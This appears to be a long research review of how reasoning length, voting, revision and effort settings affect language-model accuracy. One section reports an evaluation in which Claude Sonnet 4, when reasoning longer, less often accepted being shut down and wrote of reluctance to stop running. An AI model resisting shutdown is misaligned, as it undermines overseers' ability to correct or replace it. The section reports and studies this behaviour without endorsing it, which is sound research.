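The tightest limit removed 44% of the tokens on MATH-500 and barely changed accuracy, but on AIME 2025 it removed 38% and lowered accuracy by 13 points. Training changes more than length, but the model trained under the loosest limit lost only 1.5 points, so most of the drop probably comes from the tighter limits. Qwen3-8B's longer answers were more often wrong, but teaching it to write less did not make it more accurate on hard problems.

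The researchers also tried a gentler method, first training the model on the shortest of its own correct answers, then penalising only the tokens it wrote after first reaching the right answer. Accuracy on AIME 2025 still fell, from 68.5% to 63.9%. One possible reason is that the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones during a test, so training it to check less after right answers may also make it check less after wrong ones.

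## One long chain of reasoning against several short ones

Splitting a token budget among several short chains keeps a mistake in one from affecting the others, but it leaves each chain fewer tokens to finish a hard problem. How much the split helps also depends on how the final answer is chosen.

### How voting helps and hurts

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right. With three attempts, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote does worse than a single attempt, and adding attempts lowers its accuracy further.

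| Attempts in the vote | 1 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt right 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| Each attempt right 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 27% | 21% |

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of attempts are right and the others divide evenly among three wrong answers, a vote among three attempts is right 44.8% of the time, with ties broken at random. But if half of all attempts give the same wrong answer, a vote among many attempts will almost always return it.

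Separate attempts can also fail together, because the same question may mislead the model every time. Suppose every question on a test has two possible answers, and a model is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70%, but a majority vote among three attempts lowers it to 67.6%. If the two rates are 90% and 50%, the average is also 70%, and the vote raises it to 73.6%, which is less than half the gain in the first example.

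### What a user gets without a verifier

A user with a perfect verifier gets the pass@k score, but one who relies on voting usually scores much lower. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) measured both scores in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. In half of their tests, they skipped the reasoning by filling the trace with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished. The model still wrote out a step-by-step solution.

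The table shows results from many attempts at each problem, with a limit of 3,500 tokens per attempt on AIME and 2,400 on AMC 2023, an easier competition. The weighted vote counts answers more heavily when the model's confidence in them was higher.

| Test | Reasoning | Pass@k | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Kept | 73.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Skipped | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
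| AIME 2025 | Kept | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Skipped | 53.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 | Kept | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| AMC 2023 | Skipped | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

Skipping the reasoning raised pass@k on AIME 2025 by nearly 14 points, but it raised majority-vote accuracy, which doesn't require a verifier, by only 3.3 points, or one problem.

For single answers, skipping the reasoning helped mainly when the token budget was small. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% without the reasoning and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, keeping the reasoning was better. On LiveCodeBench, keeping it was better even with small budgets, possibly because skipping it saved few tokens there. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model scored 87.0% without thinking under a 256-token limit, and scored lower with thinking even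 when the limit was doubled. At such tight limits, thinking lowers scores mostly because the reasoning is cut off before it finishes.

The strongest results in Ma and colleagues' study come from formal theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every proof. The model matched the accuracy of full reasoning by sampling many attempts without reasoning, with a seventh of the waiting time and a quarter of the tokens. Without a verifier, the best result was on olympiad mathematics problems, where the model scored 55.8% with a ninth of the waiting time, compared with 54.1% for one full-length attempt. Ma and colleagues measured waiting time by the number of tokens in the longest attempt, not in seconds, so the ninefold saving doesn't measure the total tokens the user pays for.

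### Taking the first chains to finish

A user without a verifier can also choose an answer by its length. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 answers to each question from four reasoning models, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. They compared the shortest answer to each question with the longest and with a random one. The table gives averages over 90 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, another mathematics competition.

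| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4%, 7,083 tokens | 47.7%, 12,270 tokens | 28.9%, 19,098 tokens |
| R1-32B | 60.0%, 5,791 tokens | 55.5%, 11,218 tokens | 37.8%, 19,233 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1%, 10,109 tokens | 68.9%, 14,685 tokens | 56.7%, 21,867 tokens |
| R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3%, 12,750 tokens | 78.2%, 18,954 tokens | 58.9%, 24,615 tokens |

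Unfinished answers can't explain the gaps, because Hassid and colleagues left them out. But choosing the shortest answer did not always help. On HMMT alone, R1-32B scored 36.7% with its shortest answers and 38.3% with random ones. Like the selection experiments by Feng and colleagues, these results show only that length helps in choosing among finished attempts. Harder problems still needed more reasoning. R1-32B's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the problems and 14,400 on the hardest third.

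Choosing the shortest answer saves time but not necessarily tokens. The system runs all the chains in parallel and stops the rest as soon as one finishes. With 20 chains of the Nemotron model, this uses about 142,000 tokens in total, 11.5 times as many as one ordinary answer. At 100 tokens a second per chain, the user waits 71 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for one ordinary answer.

The first chain to finish did better on small budgets than a majority vote that used the same total number of tokens. Voting overtook it at about 45,000 tokens per question for R1-32B, 60,000 for QwQ-32B and 100,000 for R1. Hassid and colleagues did better than either method by waiting for the first three chains to finish and voting among those. This beat ordinary voting at every budget, by about 4 points for R1 at 100,000 tokens, and gave the answer up to a third sooner, since an ordinary vote has to wait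 for the slowest chain.

The method that uses the fewest tokens may not be the fastest. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared voting with a single chain of up to 8,192 tokens on MATH-500, using a later version of s1-32B. The single chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster.

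The time saved also depends on the hardware. On the processor that Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested, generating sixteen texts at once slowed each to a third of the speed of a text generated alone. At that speed, sixteen parallel chains finish sooner than one long chain only if each is less than a third as long.

### Revising an answer or starting again

A model can also use its tokens to revise an earlier answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model that predates reasoning models, to improve on its previous answers. They also trained a scoring model to judge the answers, which it did imperfectly. On 500 competition problems, a sequence of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent answers, whether the scoring model or a vote picked the final one.

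The best mix of revisions and fresh attempts depended on the question's difficulty. With 128 answers per question, using only revisions worked best on easy questions, and combining revisions with fresh attempts worked best on hard ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that revision suits an answer that is already nearly right, while fresh attempts can find a different approach. Later revisions turned about 38% of right answers wrong, so recovering them required the vote or the scoring model.

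Snell and colleagues also used the scoring model to guide a search that extends only the most promising partial solutions. On fairly hard questions, this did better than scoring complete answers. On easy ones, accuracy fell as the search grew, apparently because the search favored text that scored well but was wrong. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

Snell and colleagues matched the performance of 256 independent answers with 64 by choosing the best mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each difficulty level. But they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 answers and did not count the computation this took. The fourfold reduction is therefore what a system could achieve if each question's difficulty were already known.

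Later studies disagree on whether revision beats independent attempts:

| Study | What both methods had in equal measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chopra (2025), *The Sequential Edge* | Maximum tokens | Revision, in 43 of 45 comparisons |
| Gu, De and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* | Number of answers | Independent attempts |
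| Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* | Average tokens used | Revision |

Sharma and Chopra found their largest gap on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with a vote among six separate ones. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which probably explains much of the difference, because successive attempts can continue unfinished work while separate ones have to start over. In Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiment, a small Qwen model with a similar limit ran out of tokens on every AIME problem.

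Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to answer again or to review their previous response. Independent attempts did better than these sequential ones on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Models that could see their earlier answers tended to repeat them. On one problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth answers were nearly identical, and both gave 147 when the right answer was 735. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, so prompt length did not cause the gap. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of exploration. But Gemini also used fewer thinking tokens when it could see its earlier answers, averaging under 2,000 in some cases, so the independent attempts used more computation.

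The ByteDance-led study by Zhang, Guo and colleagues gives the best comparison at equal token counts. They trained a model with 36 billion weights to write programs, criticize them and revise them. On 456 competition programming problems, it solved about 34% in a single attempt of 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, it solved 49% by revising and 45% by choosing among independent programs. Revision levelled off at about 55%. Running sixteen chains of revisions side by side raised the score to 61%, but took 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 127 times as many as a single attempt.

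Voting doesn't work well for programs, because two correct ones can look completely different. The model therefore judged its own programs, though imperfectly. In a separate test of an earlier version with eight independent programs per problem, at least one program was correct for 54% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 48%.

Revision seems to work best when a model has learned to revise and has a specific criticism to respond to. Just asking a model to try again provides neither, and a fresh attempt may be a better use of the effort.

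### A small model with many attempts or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also compared their model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total computation for training and answering. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each training token, and answering takes about 2 per weight for each token written. If the larger model has M times as many weights, the smaller one can write

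M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as many tokens, where R is the number of tokens written in use divided by the number of training tokens. With M at 14, the smaller model can write about 258 times as many tokens when R is 0.16, but only 16 times as many when R is 22. What it saves in training has to cover every question it ever answers, so a heavily used model has less to spend on each.

The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions or with light use, and the larger one on hard questions or with heavy use. The larger model gave only one answer per question, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have done with more attempts. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that a model with 1 billion weights could beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. That result also relied on a scoring model, so it may not hold for voting alone.

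### Products that run several chains at once

Google offers parallel reasoning as Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025), a Google product director, attributes the mode's high scores to exploring several hypotheses at once. TechTarget describes the earlier Gemini 2.5 version as revising and combining ideas before it answers, which is more than choosing among finished answers by vote.

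On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports scores of 84.6% for the February 2026 version of Deep Think and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview at its high setting. The two systems have different version numbers, so Deep Think's parallel reasoning may account for only part of the gap.

These scores don't show whether the extra computation was worthwhile. Judging that would require the total number of tokens across all chains, including discarded ones. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* gives the subscription price of the 2025 version as $250 a month, but a flat fee doesn't show the cost per question. Comparing Deep Think with OpenAI's Pro models on cost would require token totals for both on the same questions.

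## Tasks designed so that longer reasoning fails

Competition mathematics and programming problems take many steps, so longer reasoning can help with them. A few research groups have instead built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to hurt performance. Many of these tasks ask a question that a model can answer immediately, but add material that might mislead the model if it keeps reasoning.

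In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on such tasks: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

### Requested length and natural length

In the controlled setup, the researchers prompted models with a token budget of up to 16,384, a phrase such as "think harder", and an instruction in capital letters to use all of their thinking tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings instead. For a budget of zero, they turned thinking off in the Claude models and gave the open-weight models an empty reasoning trace. Each model answered every question three times at each budget. The models still controlled when they stopped, so their reasoning grew with the requested budget but not in proportion.

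In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and didn't mention a reasoning budget. The researchers drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They compared accuracy across the shortest answers to all the questions, the second-shortest answers, and so on. This keeps differences in difficulty between questions from affecting the comparison, but a run that gets stuck can still be longer and wrong. The controlled setup gives better evidence about the effect of length, because the researchers chose the budget.

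### Counting two fruits

Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 questions with one to five misleading mathematical statements and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code. In one question, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. How many fruits do you have? The answer to this and every other question in the set is 2. The table shows how accuracy changed as the reasoning got longer.

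| Distractor and setup | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, controlled | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | No clear trend | Stable, near 100% |
| Mathematics, natural | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | 70% to 30% with five distractors | Slight fall, still above 92% |
| Code, controlled | Nearly 100% to about 80% | No clear trend | Rose, from a lower level |
| Code, natural | Smaller fall | No clear trend | Rose with one distractor, mixed with more |

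In the traces, the models typically started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details and got the question wrong. Gema and colleagues noticed that the models tried to use everything in the prompt, which helps when all of it is relevant.

R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic result in the study, but it appeared only in the natural setup. R1's accuracy did not decline like this when it was prompted to reason more. A likely explanation is that the distractors misled R1 on only some attempts, and those attempts ran long and ended in a wrong answer.

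Opus 4 lost accuracy in both setups, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of its errors. The instruction to use every token may have made this worse. In a third setup, the researchers told the models they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the mathematical distractors, but Opus 4 lost less on the code distractors. Part of the loss may also come from switching reasoning on rather than extending it, because the best scores came with little or no reasoning.

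Models already get almost all of these questions right without longer reasoning, so it can correct very few answers. As on the easy set in the flip model, even a small chance of making a right answer wrong outweighs those few corrections.

The models also had more trouble with numbers and code that looked as if they might belong in the calculation than with text that plainly had nothing to do with counting. Gema and colleagues tried the same counting questions with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and the behaviour of language models, including a claim that 90% of models agreed with the user that the total was 4. The largest drop in accuracy was about 2 points.

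### Trivial questions that look like famous problems

The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. In one of their questions, Gema and colleagues describe a room of n people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, then ask how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. They report that Google DeepMind put a similar question on a recruitment page in February 2025 to catch applicants who used language models.

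On 812 such questions, Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate when prompted to reason more. They often began their reasoning by naming the paradox, then applied its solution to a question that didn't need it.

Adding distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, whereas it lowered accuracy on the fruit questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text hid the resemblance to a famous problem, so o3 answered the question actually asked. They list OpenAI's models overfitting to familiar framings as one of five failures of longer reasoning. But a model can mistake a question for a famous one without reasoning for long. Their evidence compares more and less recognisable questions, and o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable across reasoning lengths in the natural setup.

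### Predicting students' grades

The most realistic task uses a public dataset about students. The model predicts a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from their daily hours of study and sleep, stress level and other habits. Gema and colleagues scored the predictions for 500 students by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

Study time has the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With no reasoning, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. As its reasoning budget grew, they followed study time less and sleep and stress more. It is easy to write a plausible explanation of why a tired, anxious student would get bad grades, and such reasoning apparently led the model to use these features even though they predicted little in this dataset.

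When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, all the models made smaller errors. For every model except o3-mini, longer reasoning also stopped making the predictions worse. In their reasoning traces, the models looked for the most similar students among the examples. A user who has past cases can therefore fix most of this problem by adding a few to the prompt.

Even without examples, only four of the nine models clearly got worse in the controlled setup, and Qwen3-32B improved. A change of only 0.05 on a ten-point grading scale counted as clear. R1's numbers are the least reliable because it sometimes returned a student's ID number instead of a grade. A few such mistakes could change its average error more than the length of its reasoning did.

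### Logic-grid puzzles

The last main task consists of 200 puzzles. In each, the model has to use a list of clues to match people with jobs, positions and other properties, then answer a question such as which position the designer is in. The grids range from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and all but the largest include irrelevant clues.

The abstract reports that all models had difficulty keeping their focus on these puzzles. That describes the natural setup, where all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the controlled setup, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall with larger budgets, although the two Claude 4 models improved, got worse and then recovered along the way. The other five models showed no clear trend. (In one place the paper describes a pronounced decline for R1 in the controlled setup, but its own summary of the results classes R1 as noisy.)

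Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose their own reasoning length than when someone else sets it. A simpler explanation is that models reason for longer when they are stuck. When models chose their own length, they worked through the clues in order in the shortest traces, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept questioning earlier deductions.

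The token limit may also have hurt the longest answers. Gema and colleagues estimate that an 8 by 8 grid takes about 6,400 tokens (100 for each of 64 cells), well below their limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. But this estimate assumes that the model never has to backtrack.

### How many results declined

Gema and colleagues counted a result as a decline or an improvement only if the confidence intervals didn't overlap and either accuracy changed by more than 2 points or grade error changed by more than 0.05. Each row below covers the nine models.

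| Task | Controlled: declined | Controlled: no clear trend | Controlled: improved | Natural: declined | Natural: no clear trend | Natural: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Logic grids | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
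| Total | 11 | 23 | 11 | 21 | 24 | 0 |

The researchers built these tasks so that longer reasoning would lower accuracy, but when they asked models for more reasoning, as many results improved as declined. Eight of the eleven declines came from Claude models. Results in the natural setup look much worse for long reasoning, but nearly half of the declines there come from the logic grids, where asking for more reasoning did not lower any model's accuracy.

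Any general warning based on these tasks should also account for the tests on which longer reasoning did no harm. Gema and colleagues gave Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 four sets of school arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. None of the models got worse as they reasoned longer. They also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of these redefines a symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and checks whether the model uses the new value. Longer reasoning mostly helped on these nine tasks or made no difference.

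The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens regardless of what the prompt asked for. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, but its reasoning averaged nearly 16,000 tokens. Perhaps modern models avoid this drop on easy arithmetic mainly because they stop reasoning early.

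### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions that have no objectively correct answer. These cover an AI system's attitudes, such as its interest in power or its willingness to accept changes to its goals. One question is whether the model is okay with being unplugged now that its developers have built a better assistant.

| Model | Answers accepting shutdown, short or no reasoning | Answers accepting shutdown, long reasoning |
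|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |

Sonnet 4's 13-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, even though Gema and colleagues singled out this set of 953 questions because it had the clearest trends. Picking the most striking of many comparisons can make a chance result look like a real effect, but this fall is large enough to stand out even among the 135 combinations of model and question set. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall is nearly six standard errors of the difference.

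Most of the 135 combinations were flat or noisy, and Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on the shutdown questions. Several models scored lower on accepting changes to their goals when reasoning was turned on, but longer reasoning had little further effect.

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. When allowed to reason at length, it often wrote about reluctance to stop helping people, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated. The short answer may be a stock reply learned in training, and the long one may be what a model produces when asked to examine its feelings at length. Neither is good evidence of what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off, since the test records only which option it picked. But the difference is a reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, as Gema and colleagues recommend,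 because a safety test with short reasoning can miss answers that appear only with long reasoning.

Other safety results favour more reasoning. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. According to Gema and colleagues' summary, more test-time compute made models more robust to these attacks, although the models sometimes got trapped in unproductive loops. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can become better at resisting attacks and also more willing to express a wish to continue running.

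### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

Gema and colleagues built most of their tasks themselves, whereas *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology. It uses six kinds of task on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and compares how the same models perform when answering directly and when writing a chain of thought. Most of the models were ordinary ones that were prompted to reason.

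| Task | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: with reasoning | Claude 3 Opus: direct | Claude 3 Opus: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Learning labels with exceptions (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
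| Choosing the best of four apartments | 80% | 87% | 72% | 84% |

In the first three tasks, the information the model needs is hard to capture in words. The grammar task gives the model 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then a new string that either follows them or has one letter wrong. The pattern is hard to state, and a model that tries may settle on a rule that is too simple. In the face task, all the candidates match the same description of features such as age, hair and eye colour, so a model that describes the face in those terms loses the details that distinguish it.

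The third task shows most clearly how reasoning can mislead. The model must learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the label correctly for eight of the ten, but only the licence plate identifies every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had all ten right by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it kept applying the eight-out-of-ten rule and still had only about eight right after 15 rounds. An explicit instruction to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the model could reason with the right method but didn't use it unprompted.

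The other three tasks depend on human limits that models don't share, or on skills that models lack. People struggle to remember dozens of statements about apartments, but a model can reread them all and add up the advantages. People judge tilted cups better when they imagine the movement, which the models probably couldn't do with or without a chain of thought. Some of the worst scores in these tasks come from missing answers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 42% to 6% on the closest apartment choices because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning.

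The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. GPT-4o scored only 87.5% on the full set of 4,400, a surprisingly large difference for a random subset. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it reasoned before answering is better evidence that reasoning hurts performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not fall with reasoning.

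Liu and colleagues tested whether human weaknesses help predict where reasoning hurts models by comparing their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues, which measure the effect of a chain of thought across various models and tasks. None of 100,000 random draws of 50 results from the 378 had as large an average loss from reasoning. This comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and different models tend to respond similarly to the same task. Still, three of the six tasks produced large losses, a high success rate for a simple rule of thumb.

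The same weakness may have a benefit. Psychologists measure implicit bias through automatic associations, for example between a social group and a trait. Models may pick up such associations much as they pick up a hidden grammar, so reasoning might disrupt both. A follow-up, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that reasoning reduces implicit bias, though only in some cases.

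### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the minimum is 31 moves for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used this and three other puzzles to compare reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On the easiest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better with fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below the limit of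 64,000 tokens.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the test's design, which required a complete list of moves. At about 10 tokens per move, 15 disks would need about 328,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000, enough for only 12 or 13 disks. In another person's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely, and the models had probably seen this textbook program many times.

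Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat without leaving any actor with someone else's agent. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but models still got a failing score in the original test for not solving it.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main result still holds because models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which takes only about 100 to 200 moves. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models may stop early because they incorrectly estimate how much they can write. That would explain incomplete lists of moves, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first failure on 8 disks came at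 around move 40 of 255.

A constant error rate doesn't explain these results either. A model that makes one mistake in every 40 moves would get through the 31 moves for 5 disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on that puzzle. Larger puzzles make the model more error-prone from early on, possibly because it stops tracking the disks carefully when the task looks too long. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisits Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, similarly describes the shrinking reasoning as a sign that the models had implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

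The dispute is less about overthinking than its fame suggests. On the hardest puzzles, the models failed while writing less, so too much reasoning can't explain those failures. The evidence about harm comes from the easiest puzzles, where Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. Shojaee and colleagues mostly describe this as wasted computation. They took only 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, too few to establish small differences in accuracy with and without thinking.

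### Newer models and ordinary prompts

It is unknown whether models released in 2026 still fail on Gema and colleagues' tasks. Researchers can no longer fully repeat the experiments on some of these models, because Anthropic's newest models always have thinking on. Much of the original evidence against long reasoning comes from how well the Claude models did with thinking off.

Tests from 2026 on other tasks suggest that the problem persists. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple letter tasks, such as recognising palindromes. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's score. On the commonsense trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped when a model had to work out what a speaker really meant. It hurt in some categories where the model's first intuition was sometimes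 right, including questions that invite a mistake in everyday physics. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, models often worked backwards from the listed answers to try to justify one. They were harder to distract when made to think first and only then match their conclusion to the options.

Real prompts often contain irrelevant material, such as old emails, search results or pasted documents, but the experiments suggest that this alone does not make long reasoning harmful. The harm was clearest when the quick answer was nearly always right and the irrelevant material looked as if it belonged in the calculation. Gema and colleagues found that models coped with obviously unrelated remarks and easy distractors. They say that their artificial tasks may understate these failures in complex real situations. That could be true, but they wrote the tasks after finding that accuracy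 did not fall with longer reasoning on existing tests, which makes the failures look more common than they are.

In a more lifelike test of misleading material, thinking made little difference for most models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much models favour a source because it describes a plausible method. The models did this even without thinking, and thinking didn't correct it. On the paper's index, the effect went from 0.48 without thinking to 0.53 with it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.35 to 0.33 for Haiku 4.5, but it rose from 0.11 to 0.24 for Qwen3-32B.

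Claude Opus 4, which lost 10 to 20 points on the fruit questions, did better with thinking on the American law-school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on 77 questions from an official test, the model scored 90.9% without thinking and 98.7% with it. Thinking corrected six answers and introduced no new errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the gain was 2.5 points, all from the logical reasoning section, while reading comprehension scores barely changed.

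These results allow a rough estimate of how common traps must be to matter overall. If longer reasoning lowers a model's accuracy by 15 points on prompts like the fruit questions and raises it by 2.5 points on all others, it lowers average accuracy only when more than one prompt in seven is a trap. Traps are probably far rarer than that in ordinary use, though none of these studies measured how often they occur. A service that handles mostly easy lookups in cluttered documents could come closer to that threshold, because more of its prompts would be traps and the rest would gain less from longer reasoning.

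## Effort settings in current models: gains, losses and cost

Most people who use these models choose an effort setting rather than a number of reasoning tokens, and they choose it before they know how hard the task will be. Afterwards they can see whether the model succeeded, but not whether it would have succeeded at a lower setting. Economists call this kind of purchase a credence good. Car repair is another example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed every new part.

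Sun and colleagues measured the effect of extra effort by running eight models on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, changing only the effort setting. The models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The highest setting tested was max for the open-weight models and xhigh for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, whose max setting was too expensive to test.

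### What a higher average hides

Average scores usually rose with effort. On AIME, seven of the eight models did better at the top setting than at their lowest reasoning setting. But a model can solve more tasks overall and still fail some that it solved with less effort. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, yet it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

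On the agent tests, more effort sometimes reduced the number of tasks solved. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest reasoning setting that they had solved at their lowest.

These losses don't show that effort made the models worse at particular tasks, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. If a model solves a task half the time, there is a 25% chance that it passes on one run and fails on the next at the same setting. Twenty such tasks would produce, on average, five losses and five gains. GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains are unremarkable, because a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time if each change were equally likely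 to be a loss or a gain.

To check their results, Sun and colleagues used published runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four attempts per setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four attempts at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh. But chance alone can produce such losses. A model that solves a task a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 32% chance of none, so about 22% of such tasks would count as lost with no change in ability. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. A user who raises the effort may therefore lose some of the successes of a lower-effort run, but this can also happen when rerunning the model at the same setting.

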